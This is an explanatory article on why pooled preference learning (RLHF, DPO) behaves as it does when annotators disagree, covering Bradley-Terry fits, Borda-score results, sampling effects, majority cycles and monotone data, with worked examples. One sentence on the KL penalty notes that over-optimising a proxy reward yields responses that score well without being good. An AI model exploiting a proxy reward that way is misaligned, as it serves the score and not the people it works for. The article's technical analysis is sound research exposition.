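# Why simple preference learning works when people disagree, and what the preference data must be like

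## Learning one reward from many people's comparisons

Preference learning trains language models on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train the first ChatGPT. Developers pool comparisons from many annotators, fit a single scoring function (the reward) to the pool, and train the model to write responses that score well. A reward fitted with no record of who made which comparison is a pooled reward model. It treats the annotators as if they all wanted the same thing, but their preferences are heterogeneous, meaning that they differ because of people's tastes and values and not only because of mistakes.

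Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, gives good reasons to expect problems when fitting one reward to many people's comparisons. Yet people widely judge the resulting models useful. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why the trained models perform so well when fitting the reward violates nearly every basic requirement of social choice theory. Theorists have offered several answers, and each depends on what the preference data are like.

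### From comparisons to a trained model

After pretraining, a language model only continues text, so developers first fine-tune it on example questions and answers, then train it on preferences. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this process, used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for fitting the reward and 31,000 for the final training against it.

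To collect comparisons, the developer samples two or more responses to each prompt and asks annotators which they prefer. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is. Annotators for early Claude models used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. But Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that almost everyone reduces such answers to one chosen and one rejected response before training. A slight preference then counts as much as a strong one.

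The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into one number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

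Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the reward means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the average negative log-probability of those choices:

$$L(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower.

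Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators choose response a over response b, and that nothing else constrains the scores. The loss is lowest when a's score is 0.41 higher than b's, because $\sigma(0.41)$ is 0.6. With only two responses, the fitted reward always gives the majority's choice the higher score, but this can fail when there is a third.

In the last step the developer trains the model itself (the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, written $\pi$) to produce responses with a high reward:

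$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Developers need the penalty because the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising too much against it produces responses that score well without being good.

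This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta=0.1$. When the penalty is weak, the highest-reward response gets nearly all of the probability, so it matters a great deal which response ranks first.

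Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry probability uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels, and what remains is a loss in the policy alone:

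$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

With DPO, the developer can train the model directly on the recorded pairs, without first fitting a reward or sampling new responses during training. DPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry model and, as Lambert stresses, still fits a reward implicitly, so pooling many people's comparisons raises the same questions for DPO as for RLHF.

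Human preferences have a narrower role in 2026 than they had in 2022. For mathematics and code, developers now train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer is right or the tests pass, and Lambert places the main innovation in that area. Preference training remains a standard stage and covers what no program can check, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Training for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 ends with a stage that mixes both kinds of reward. However, much of the preference data no longer comes from people. In most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods, a strong language model picks the better response.

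### Random error and real disagreement

Suppose again that annotators chose a over b in 60 percent of comparisons. Everyone might mildly prefer a but sometimes click the wrong button or judge carelessly. Or 60 percent of the annotators might firmly prefer a while the other 40 percent firmly prefer b. The pooled data would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer would have to ask the same people the same question more than once, or at least record who gave which answer.

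Bradley-Terry suits the first case, where each response has a true value that people perceive with noise, and they make more mistakes when two values are close. Annotators do show such inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar items that the same annotator had rated in PRISM, a preference dataset, and found that the ratings differed by at least 15 points in about a fifth of the pairs. Some of those gaps may be genuine preferences, since the items were similar but not identical. In his lecture, Lambert doubts that even one person's preferences meet the conditions for a single utility number to represent them, because preferences drift over time and shift with the framing of the question.

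Collecting more comparisons averages out random errors but not disagreement. A million more from the same population would only make the estimate of the 60 percent more precise.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and would rather see something else, so the fitted reward steers the chatbot away from the grant. This slightly benefits the majority but seriously harms the students who can't afford college without the grant. Error correction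 wouldn't help, because nobody made a mistake.

Most research on reward models has asked how well a reward generalises to new responses. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) call that focus reasonable if annotators do not meaningfully disagree, but cite evidence that they do. When annotators disagree, someone has to decide how to combine their preferences. Dai and Fleisig therefore treat annotators as voters, responses as candidates, and the reward model as a voting rule, even if no developer intended it as one.

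### Five voters and three responses

To see the kind of disagreement the voting rule must handle, suppose five people judge three responses to the same prompt. Response a is two lines long, b is a paragraph, and c is a full page. Three people like brevity and rank the responses a, b, c from best to worst. The other two want more substance, but less than a full page, and rank them b, c, a. None of the five ever makes an error.

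The win rate P(a beats b) is the share of people who prefer response a to response b. The comparison matrix is the table of win rates for every pair of responses, and it contains everything we can learn about these people from their pooled comparisons.

| Share preferring the row to the column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **b** | 0.4 | – | 1 |
| **c** | 0.4 | 0 | – |

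Three of five people prefer a to both b and c, so a's win rate against each is 0.6. All five prefer b to c.

More than half of the voters put response a first. It is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other response. A method is majority consistent if it ranks first any response that more than half of the voters put first, and Condorcet consistent if it ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. Pairwise majority consistency covers the whole ranking, which must agree with the majority on every pair whenever some ranking can do so. Here the majority prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, so a method that meets this condition must return a, b, c in that order.

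The proviso about "some ranking" matters because majorities can form a circle. If a third of the voters rank three responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a and the last third c, a, b, then two-thirds prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. No ranking or reward can agree with all three majorities, because a would have to come above itself. Pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement in that case. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that with just three annotators, the probability of a circle somewhere among the responses approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. That result assumes a probability model of preferences, and circles may be far less common among real annotators.

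The five voters' preferences contain no circle, but Bradley-Terry still cannot describe them. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. The odds of a over b are 3 to 2 and everyone prefers b to c, so a should beat c nearly always, but it wins only 60 percent of the time. The mismatch remains even if the preference for b over c isn't unanimous. If one of the three brevity-lovers swapped b and c, the odds of b over c would fall to 4 to 1, and Bradley-Terry would predict that a beats c 86 percent of the time, while the data would still show 60 percent. The two voters who want substance rank a below both of the longer answers, and no single scale of quality with noise produces that pattern.

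The fitted reward cannot match all three win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that it ranks responses by their Borda score, the sum of their win rates, so b comes first.

### Three meanings of "works"

Whether it is bad for b to come first depends on the goal of training, and researchers use at least three standards.

One standard is that the reward should follow the majority, in the sense of the consistency requirements above. The pooled reward for the five voters does not meet this standard, because three of them prefer a to b but the reward does not rank a above b.

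Another goal is to raise mean utility, the average over the population of how much each person values a response. Comparisons alone don't settle which response is best by this standard. Suppose the three brevity-lovers value a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, while the other two people value b at 1, c at 0.5 and a at 0. Mean utility is then 0.94 for b and 0.6 for a, so the reward that went against the majority ranked the better response first. Suppose instead that the first three value b at only 0.1, and the other two value b at 1, c at 0.9 and a at 0.8. Everyone's ranking stays the same, so the comparison matrix does too, but mean utility is now 0.92 for a and 0.46 for b, so a is better.

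The third standard is winning measured comparisons, in which people (or a model standing in for them) see responses from the trained model and a rival, and pick one. The result depends on the rival. Against a model that always writes the full page, c, a model that always writes b wins every comparison, and one that always writes a wins 60 percent. A developer who tests only against c would conclude that b is the better product, even though a beats b 60 to 40 when the two are compared directly.

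The puzzle involves more than one of these standards, and the negative theorems mostly concern majorities. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) constructs preferences under which one response beats every other by majority vote, but a fully optimised RLHF model always writes a different one. An earlier counterexample to pairwise majority consistency relied on comparing some pairs more often than others, which left open whether careful data collection would solve the problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the requirement fails even when every pair is compared equally often. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (June 2026) still called reward-based alignment "statistically fragile under general preferences".

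Much of the favourable evidence, by contrast, comes from measured comparisons. Lambert reports that preference training substantially improved Tülu 3 on chat evaluations such as Arena, where users compare answers from anonymous models. A model can do very well there and still go against the majority on some prompts, so the theorems and the leaderboard results do not strictly contradict each other.

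A method violates a requirement if it gives the wrong answer for at least one possible set of preferences, however rarely annotators hold them, so a violation doesn't show that the method fails often. Dai and Fleisig add that the requirements come from elections, where a fixed set of voters typically ranks all the candidates and the aim is to pick a winner. An annotator sees a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the reward must score responses that nobody has ever compared. They doubt that the majority requirement, for one, translates clearly to that setting. This is a fair objection to using the theorems to judge deployed models, but it doesn't solve the problem for the three annotators who prefer brevity, because the developer did collect their comparisons.

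Pooled training is safe in one case, when Bradley-Terry correctly describes the population's win rates. A Condorcet winner then exists, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that fully optimised RLHF converges to it. The five voters fall outside that case, even though their preferences are ordinary. Whether pooled training serves a real population therefore depends on how the population's win rates depart from Bradley-Terry and how those departures affect the fitted reward.

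## What the fitted reward computes when preferences differ

Three of the five voters rank the responses a, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a. Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce their win rates, but fitting it still gives each response a score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved their Borda result for populations with any preferences. They assume that annotators compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the fit can set each response's score freely. The last assumption is a simplification, because an actual reward model computes the scores for all prompts from one shared set of weights.

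### Why the order is the Borda order

The proof takes only a few lines, given here in the version of Xiao and colleagues. Write $p_{ij}$ for P(i beats j) and $r_i$ for the score of response i. The loss, added up over all pairs, is

$$L=-\sum_{i<j}\big[p_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)+p_{ji}\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\big]$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every score is zero. The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, and $p_{kj}+p_{jk}=1$, so the pair of k and j contributes $-[p_{kj}-\sigma(r_k-r_j)]$ to the derivative for $r_k$. Adding up these contributions and setting the total to zero gives

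$$\sum_{j\neq k}p_{kj}=\sum_{j\neq k}\sigma(r_k-r_j)$$

The left side is the Borda score of k in the data, $B_k$, and the right side is the Borda score the fitted model predicts for k. Because the two are equal, the model gets each response's total right even if every individual win rate it predicts is wrong.

Now subtract the equation for j from the equation for i:

$$B_i-B_j=\sum_{k\neq i,j}\big[\sigma(r_i-r_k)-\sigma(r_j-r_k)\big]+\big[\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\sigma(r_j-r_i)\big]$$

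Because $\sigma$ is increasing, every bracket is positive if $r_i>r_j$, negative if $r_i<r_j$, and zero if $r_i=r_j$. So $i$ has the higher reward exactly when it has the higher Borda score.

The argument works only if the loss has a minimum. If one response beat all the others every time, raising its score would always lower the loss, and the score would grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a penalty on large scores, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k r_k^2$. This adds the term $\lambda(r_i-r_j)$ to the right side of the last equation. The term has the same sign as the brackets, so the order doesn't change.

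Since $\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)=r_i-\log(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})$, we can also write the loss as

$$L=-\sum_k B_k\,r_k+\sum_{i<j}\log\big(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}\big)$$

This formula depends on the win rates only through the Borda scores. Two populations with the same Borda scores therefore get the same rewards, even if their majorities disagree.

### The five voters' rewards

Summing each row of the comparison matrix gives Borda scores of 1.2 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for c. We can get the same scores by counting points as in a Borda election, with two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last, then dividing by the number of voters. Response a gets 6 points, b gets 7 and c gets 2 from the five voters.

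Only differences between rewards matter, so we can fix a's reward at 0. Solving the equations numerically then gives 0.305 for b and −1.241 for c, with these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| a over c | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| b over c | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Response b comes first because of c. In the direct comparison, b's win rate is 0.2 lower than a's, but against c it is 0.4 higher, and the Borda score adds these win rates. Without c in the data, a would come first. Although b's lead is small, a policy trained with $\beta=0.1$ writes b about 21 times as often as a if the reference model writes them equally often.

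In a second group of five people, two rank the responses a > b > c, two rank them b > a > c, and one ranks them c > b > a. The Borda scores of a, b and c are again 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so the rewards are the same as for the first group. But in this group three people prefer b to a, so the reward agrees with the majority on every pair, and the fitted win rates are all within 0.03 of the actual rates. A developer who saw only the rewards couldn't tell which group had supplied the comparisons.

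Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose two of the three people who like brevity claim to prefer the full page (c) to the paragraph (b). Then b's Borda score falls to 1.0, c's rises to 0.8, and a, their favorite, comes first with 1.2. They risk little by lying, because c still finishes last.

### When annotators see some responses more often

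Developers usually sample the responses from a model, which writes some of them far more often than others. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the Borda result to this case. They assume that both responses in a comparison come independently from a distribution $D$. With enough data, the reward then ranks responses by a weighted Borda score:

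$$B_D(y)=\sum_{y'}D(y')\,P(y\text{ beats }y')$$

This is the probability that y beats a response drawn from $D$, counting a comparison of y with itself as one half. The proof is almost the same as before. The pair of k and j now has weight $D(k)D(j)$ in the derivative with respect to $r_k$, the common factor $D(k)$ cancels, and the right side of the equation still increases with $r_k$. The result also applies to DPO, where the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's ranks responses in the same order.

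In the five-voter example, suppose the sampling model writes a and b equally often. Then b comes first only if c makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Below a fifth, a comes first and the reward agrees with the majority. The same five people with the same preferences can produce either result, depending on how often the model wrote a full page.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a much smaller change is enough. Two equally large groups judge three responses. One group values them at 6, 1 and 4, the other at 3, 9 and 4, and each person chooses according to Bradley-Terry with their group's values. If the first two responses are equally common, raising the third response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the first two in the fitted reward. More data wouldn't prevent this, because the result already assumes unlimited data. However, the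 first two responses are almost tied, winning 49.8 and 50.2 percent of their direct comparisons, so a small change can reverse them.

They found similar sensitivity using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. From the answers of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, they estimated how much each group would value each of the four answers. With equal sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of every group. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers gave a different answer the highest score. The survey didn't ask people to compare pairs of answers, so the win rates come from an assumed model of choice. The example therefore shows only that realistic disagreement can produce this sensitivity.

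The weighted Borda score also helps explain why pooled training does well in measured comparisons. The response with the highest reward is the one that wins most often against the model that supplied the data. Against a model that writes a, b and c equally often, always writing b wins 63 percent of comparisons and always writing a wins 57 percent. If the developer samples the data from the reference model and later tests the trained model against it, training has aimed for the same win rate that the test measures. The highest-reward response isn't guaranteed to do best against other models, such as one that always writes a.

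### The nearest Bradley-Terry model

Sometimes no sampling distribution of this kind describes the data, for instance because the developer deliberately chose certain pairs for comparison. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show what the fit computes in general. If $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that involve i and j, then

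$$L(r)=\text{constant}+\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is zero when the fitted win rate $q$ equals the actual win rate $p$ and grows as they move apart. The formula holds because the average loss on a pair is this divergence plus the entropy of the annotators' choices, and the entropy doesn't depend on the rewards. The fit is therefore a projection, meaning that it picks the set of win rates closest to the data among those Bradley-Terry can produce, with frequently compared pairs counting for more.

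For the five voters, the divergences at the best fit are 0.06 for a and b, 0.08 for a and c, and 0.19 for b and c, for a total of 0.333. The best set of rewards that doesn't put b above a gives a and b equal rewards and has a total of 0.348. Those rewards match the comparison of a and b better, but they predict that b beats c only 80 percent of the time, when everyone in the data prefers b. The fitted reward ranks b above a, against the majority, because this slightly improves the overall fit. If annotators compared a with b more than twice as often as either of the other pairs, a would come first.

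Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection account on synthetic data with 16 items. They started with win rates that obey Bradley-Terry, then altered them to violate it while keeping the same nearest Bradley-Terry model. They trained small neural networks on samples from both versions. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the data that obeyed Bradley-Terry. On the altered data it fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the learned scores came at least as close to the expected target. More comparisons cannot remove the remaining gap, because it comes from the model's wrong assumption.

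### When the fit is exact

The fit reproduces every win rate when the population already obeys Bradley-Terry. Pukdee and colleagues identify a way of producing data that guarantees this. Suppose that for a given prompt the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. If $p_+(i)$ is the probability that the chosen response is i and $p_-(i)$ is the probability that the rejected response is i, then the odds of i over j in the data are

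$$\frac{p_+(i)\,p_-(j)}{p_+(j)\,p_-(i)}=\frac{p_+(i)/p_-(i)}{p_+(j)/p_-(j)}$$

The right side is one number for i divided by one number for j, as Bradley-Terry requires, and the reward is $r(i)=\log\frac{p_+(i)}{p_-(i)}$.

A developer can arrange this independence by having a strong model write all the chosen responses and a weak model write all the rejected ones. A response that the strong model writes 50 percent of the time and the weak model 20 percent of the time gets a reward of $\log 2.5$, or about 0.92. The fit is exact, but the reward measures only how much more often the strong model writes the response than the weak model does. It reflects people's preferences only to the extent that people prefer what the strong model writes.

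When people with different tastes label the data, independence usually fails. Whenever one of the five voters chooses c, the rejected response must be a, because nobody prefers c to b. We can infer from the choice of c that the annotator is one of the two who want substance, and therefore which response they would reject. Pukdee and colleagues give a different example, in which someone edits the rejected response to produce the chosen one, so the two resemble each other.

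Pukdee and colleagues suggest judging whether Bradley-Terry suits a dataset by testing whether the chosen and rejected responses are independent, though they acknowledge this may be difficult for long texts. A dataset that fails the test could still fit Bradley-Terry exactly, because independence is sufficient for an exact fit but not necessary. They prove only that for any win rates that obey Bradley-Terry, there is some independent dataset with the same win rates. For example, if annotators who obey Bradley-Terry perfectly compare pairs from a single model, the fit is exact even though their chosen and rejected responses are generally not independent. With several labels per pair, a developer could instead check directly whether the odds multiply as Bradley-Terry requires.

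Shirali and colleagues prove that even if every individual obeys Bradley-Terry, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent the whole population. Suppose half of a population prefers a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.9, and so prefers a to c with probability 0.99. The other half is indifferent among all three. In the pooled data, a beats b and b beats c 70 percent of the time. From those rates, Bradley-Terry would predict that a beats c 84 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 74 percent. The fitted reward still ranks a, b and c in the order that the majority prefers, so a misspecified model doesn't always produce a wrong ranking.

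### Majority cycles

Social choice theorists call a circle of majorities a Condorcet cycle. In the earlier example, three equal groups rank the responses in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, so every response has a Borda score of 1. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the three rewards are then equal. The fitted model predicts a 50 percent win rate for every pair, and training leaves the three responses in the same proportions as in the reference model. The comparisons among these three responses therefore have no effect on the policy, even if everyone had strong preferences.

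*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, if no pair of responses is exactly tied, some reward ranks every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. This result covers every kind of reward, not just those fitted with Bradley-Terry. Any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves, so it is enough to check triples.

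The same paper also shows that if at least three annotators each rank the same $n$ responses, their majority preferences contain a cycle with probability at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. This probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. The simplest version of this result assumes impartial culture, meaning that each annotator's ranking is drawn at random with all $n!$ orders equally likely.

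The probability of a cycle rises quickly because more responses form more triples, each of which may be cyclic. Three annotators can rank three responses in $6^3=216$ ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so under impartial culture the chance for one triple is 1 in 18. From 100 responses we can form 33 triples that share no responses. The rankings within them are independent, so the chance that at least one contains a cycle is about 85 percent, even without counting overlapping triples. Nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's annotators ranked for one prompt, contain 84 triples, of which between four and five would be cycles on average.

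Under impartial culture, no response is better than any other, which is clearly false of real responses. The paper therefore proves the same kind of bound under the Luce model, in which each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between fixed limits as the number of responses grows, so no response can become overwhelmingly better or worse than the rest.

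But the Luce model is an odd basis for doubting that rewards can represent a population, because under it the probability that a random person prefers i to j is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is Bradley-Terry with a reward of $\log\lambda_i$. So if the weights differ, the population has no cycles, and pooled training with enough comparisons would recover its preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a small panel about a very large number of responses, many of them almost equally good. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, a large enough panel would have no cycles.

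Real annotators' disagreement probably has more structure than either model allows. Both models draw every annotator's ranking independently from one common distribution, so neither includes groups with stable and different tastes. Such groups can create cycles that adding annotators wouldn't remove, as in the example of the three equal thirds, but they can also prevent cycles. Suppose an odd number of people differ only in how long they want a response to be, and each likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length. In any set of three responses, the favourite of the person with the median ideal beats each of the other two by majority, so no cycle can form. The five voters have preferences of this kind. The paper cites evidence of cyclic preferences outside AI, but its probabilities come from mathematical models and simulations, not from people's rankings of language model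 responses.

The harm from a cycle depends on which responses it involves. The paper gives an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent of the vote. The fourth also has the highest Borda score, so the fitted reward puts it first despite the cycle. The harm is greater when there is no Condorcet winner. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that three annotators have one falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Without a Condorcet winner, ties aside, a majority prefers some other response to whichever one the model settles on. The paper therefore favours Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent and can keep several responses in use when no single one beats all the others.

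## Monotone preference data

The pooled reward ranks b above a even though most of the five voters prefer a and the voters' preferences contain no cycle. So ruling out cycles doesn't guarantee that the reward follows the majority. A stronger condition does guarantee this if annotators compare every pair equally often. Psychologists studied this condition decades before anyone trained a language model on comparisons.

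Preference data are monotone if some ranking of the responses has the following property. Whenever i stands above j, response i does at least as well as j against every third response, and i wins at least half of its direct comparisons with j. If we set each response's win rate against itself to one half, a single inequality covers both parts:

$$P(i\text{ beats }k)\;\ge\;P(j\text{ beats }k)\qquad\text{for every response }k$$

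Setting k = j makes the right side one half, which gives the requirement on direct comparisons. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) defines the condition this way and calls it strong stochastic transitivity, a name from psychology. In a comparison matrix whose rows and columns follow the ranking, the condition means that win rates never fall from left to right and never rise from top to bottom.

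### Why the reward then follows the majority

With equal comparison counts, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. For i above j in the monotone ranking, the difference between the scores is

$$B_i-B_j=\sum_{k\neq i,j}\big[p_{ik}-p_{jk}\big]+\big[p_{ij}-p_{ji}\big]$$

None of the brackets is negative. If a majority strictly prefers i to j, the last one is positive, so i gets the higher reward. The monotone ranking can't place j above i in that case, because j would then win at least half of their comparisons. So the reward agrees with every strict majority, as pairwise majority consistency requires, and ranks a Condorcet winner first.

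For the five voters, the only order that could work is the majority order a, b, c. It fails because a's win rate against c is 0.6, while b's is 1.

If the two dissenters rank the responses b, a, c instead of b, c, a, they still disagree with the other three about the best response, but everyone now puts the full page, c, last.

| Share preferring the row to the column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
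| **a** | – | 0.6 | 1 |
| **b** | 0.4 | – | 1 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | – |

These data are monotone. The Borda scores are 1.6, 1.4 and 0, so the reward follows the majority. Since c never wins, the fit needs the small penalty on large scores. As before, 40 percent prefer b to a, but in the original example these two people also ranked a below c, which lowered its score.

If only one of the two dissenters changes, a beats c 80 percent of the time, and a and b tie with Borda scores of 1.4. In general, with three responses and a majority order of a, b, c, the reward puts a above b when

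$$P(b\text{ beats }c)-P(a\text{ beats }c)\;<\;P(a\text{ beats }b)-P(b\text{ beats }a)$$

Response a can do worse than b against c, as long as the shortfall is smaller than a's lead over b. Monotone data allow no shortfall, so monotonicity is a stronger condition than the majority order requires.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, drew the three win rates at random, each uniformly between 0.5 and 1, so the majority order was always a, b, c. Bradley-Terry failed to return that order in 16.6 percent of the datasets. The Borda formula gives one sixth when every pair is compared equally often. One third of the datasets in this space are monotone, and in the remaining half the reward gets the order right even though the data aren't monotone. Real win rates aren't uniformly distributed, so we can't infer much from this about how often deployed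 rewards go wrong, but it does show that a reward often gets the order right without monotone data.

Weaker versions of the condition don't suffice. Suppose again that majorities prefer a to b and b to c, with no exact ties. The versions differ in how strongly people must then prefer a to c:

| Condition | Required P(a beats c) | Requirement for the five voters, whose rate is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 0.5 | At least 0.5, met |
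| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of P(a beats b) and P(b beats c) | At least 0.6, met |
| Strong stochastic transitivity (monotone data) | At least the larger of the two | 1, not met |
| Bradley-Terry | Odds equal to the product of the other two odds | 1, not met |

The five voters' preferences satisfy weak and moderate stochastic transitivity, but the reward still contradicts the majority preference. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) prove that Borda counting and Bradley-Terry fitting both converge to an optimal ranking under a "low-noise" condition that is more general than Bradley-Terry. Shah and colleagues equate that condition with weak stochastic transitivity. If an optimal ranking must agree with the majority preferences, the two conditions can't be equivalent, because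 the five voters would be a counterexample.

Monotone data also remove the conflict between following the majority and winning measured comparisons. For the original five voters, always writing b does better than always writing a against a model that writes c. With monotone data, the top response has at least as high a win rate as any other response against every rival model, including one that writes a mixture of responses. A developer who tests against a poorly chosen rival still gets an unrepresentative win rate, but no other response will score higher than the top one.

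Even with monotone data, the reward may not rank options by average utility. In the changed population, suppose the three brevity-lovers value a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, and the other two value b at 1, a at 0.1 and c at 0. The data are monotone and the reward ranks a first, but mean utility is 0.94 for b and 0.64 for a. We need a further assumption, such as symmetric variation in tastes, to connect win rates to average utility.

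### Which populations have monotone data

Disagreement alone doesn't break the condition. Suppose every response has a quality $q_i$ that everyone recognises, and each person's value for it is that quality plus a personal taste. If the tastes are independent across people and responses and all come from one distribution, then

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=F(q_i-q_j)$$

where $F$ is the distribution function of the difference between two such tastes. $F$ never decreases, so a higher $q_i$ means an equal or higher win rate against every k, and the data are monotone. A particular bell-shaped distribution, the Gumbel, gives Bradley-Terry. The normal distribution gives the Thurstone model, the other classic model of paired comparisons. Nothing in the argument requires the personal part to be a mistake. Each person could hold the same tastes for life and the win rates would be the same.

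People can also differ in how reliably they choose. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu et al., 2019) proposes a model in which all users share the same item scores but differ in accuracy. Pooled data from such users generally does not fit the Bradley-Terry model, but it is still monotone. Each user's win rates satisfy the inequalities for the same ranking, so their average does too.

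The same reasoning applies to any mixture of groups whose own data are monotone in a common ranking. One example is the earlier population in which half the people are indifferent among all three responses. Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce its pooled win rates, but a beats c 74 percent of the time, more than the 70 percent for a over b and for b over c. The data are therefore monotone, and the fitted order is correct.

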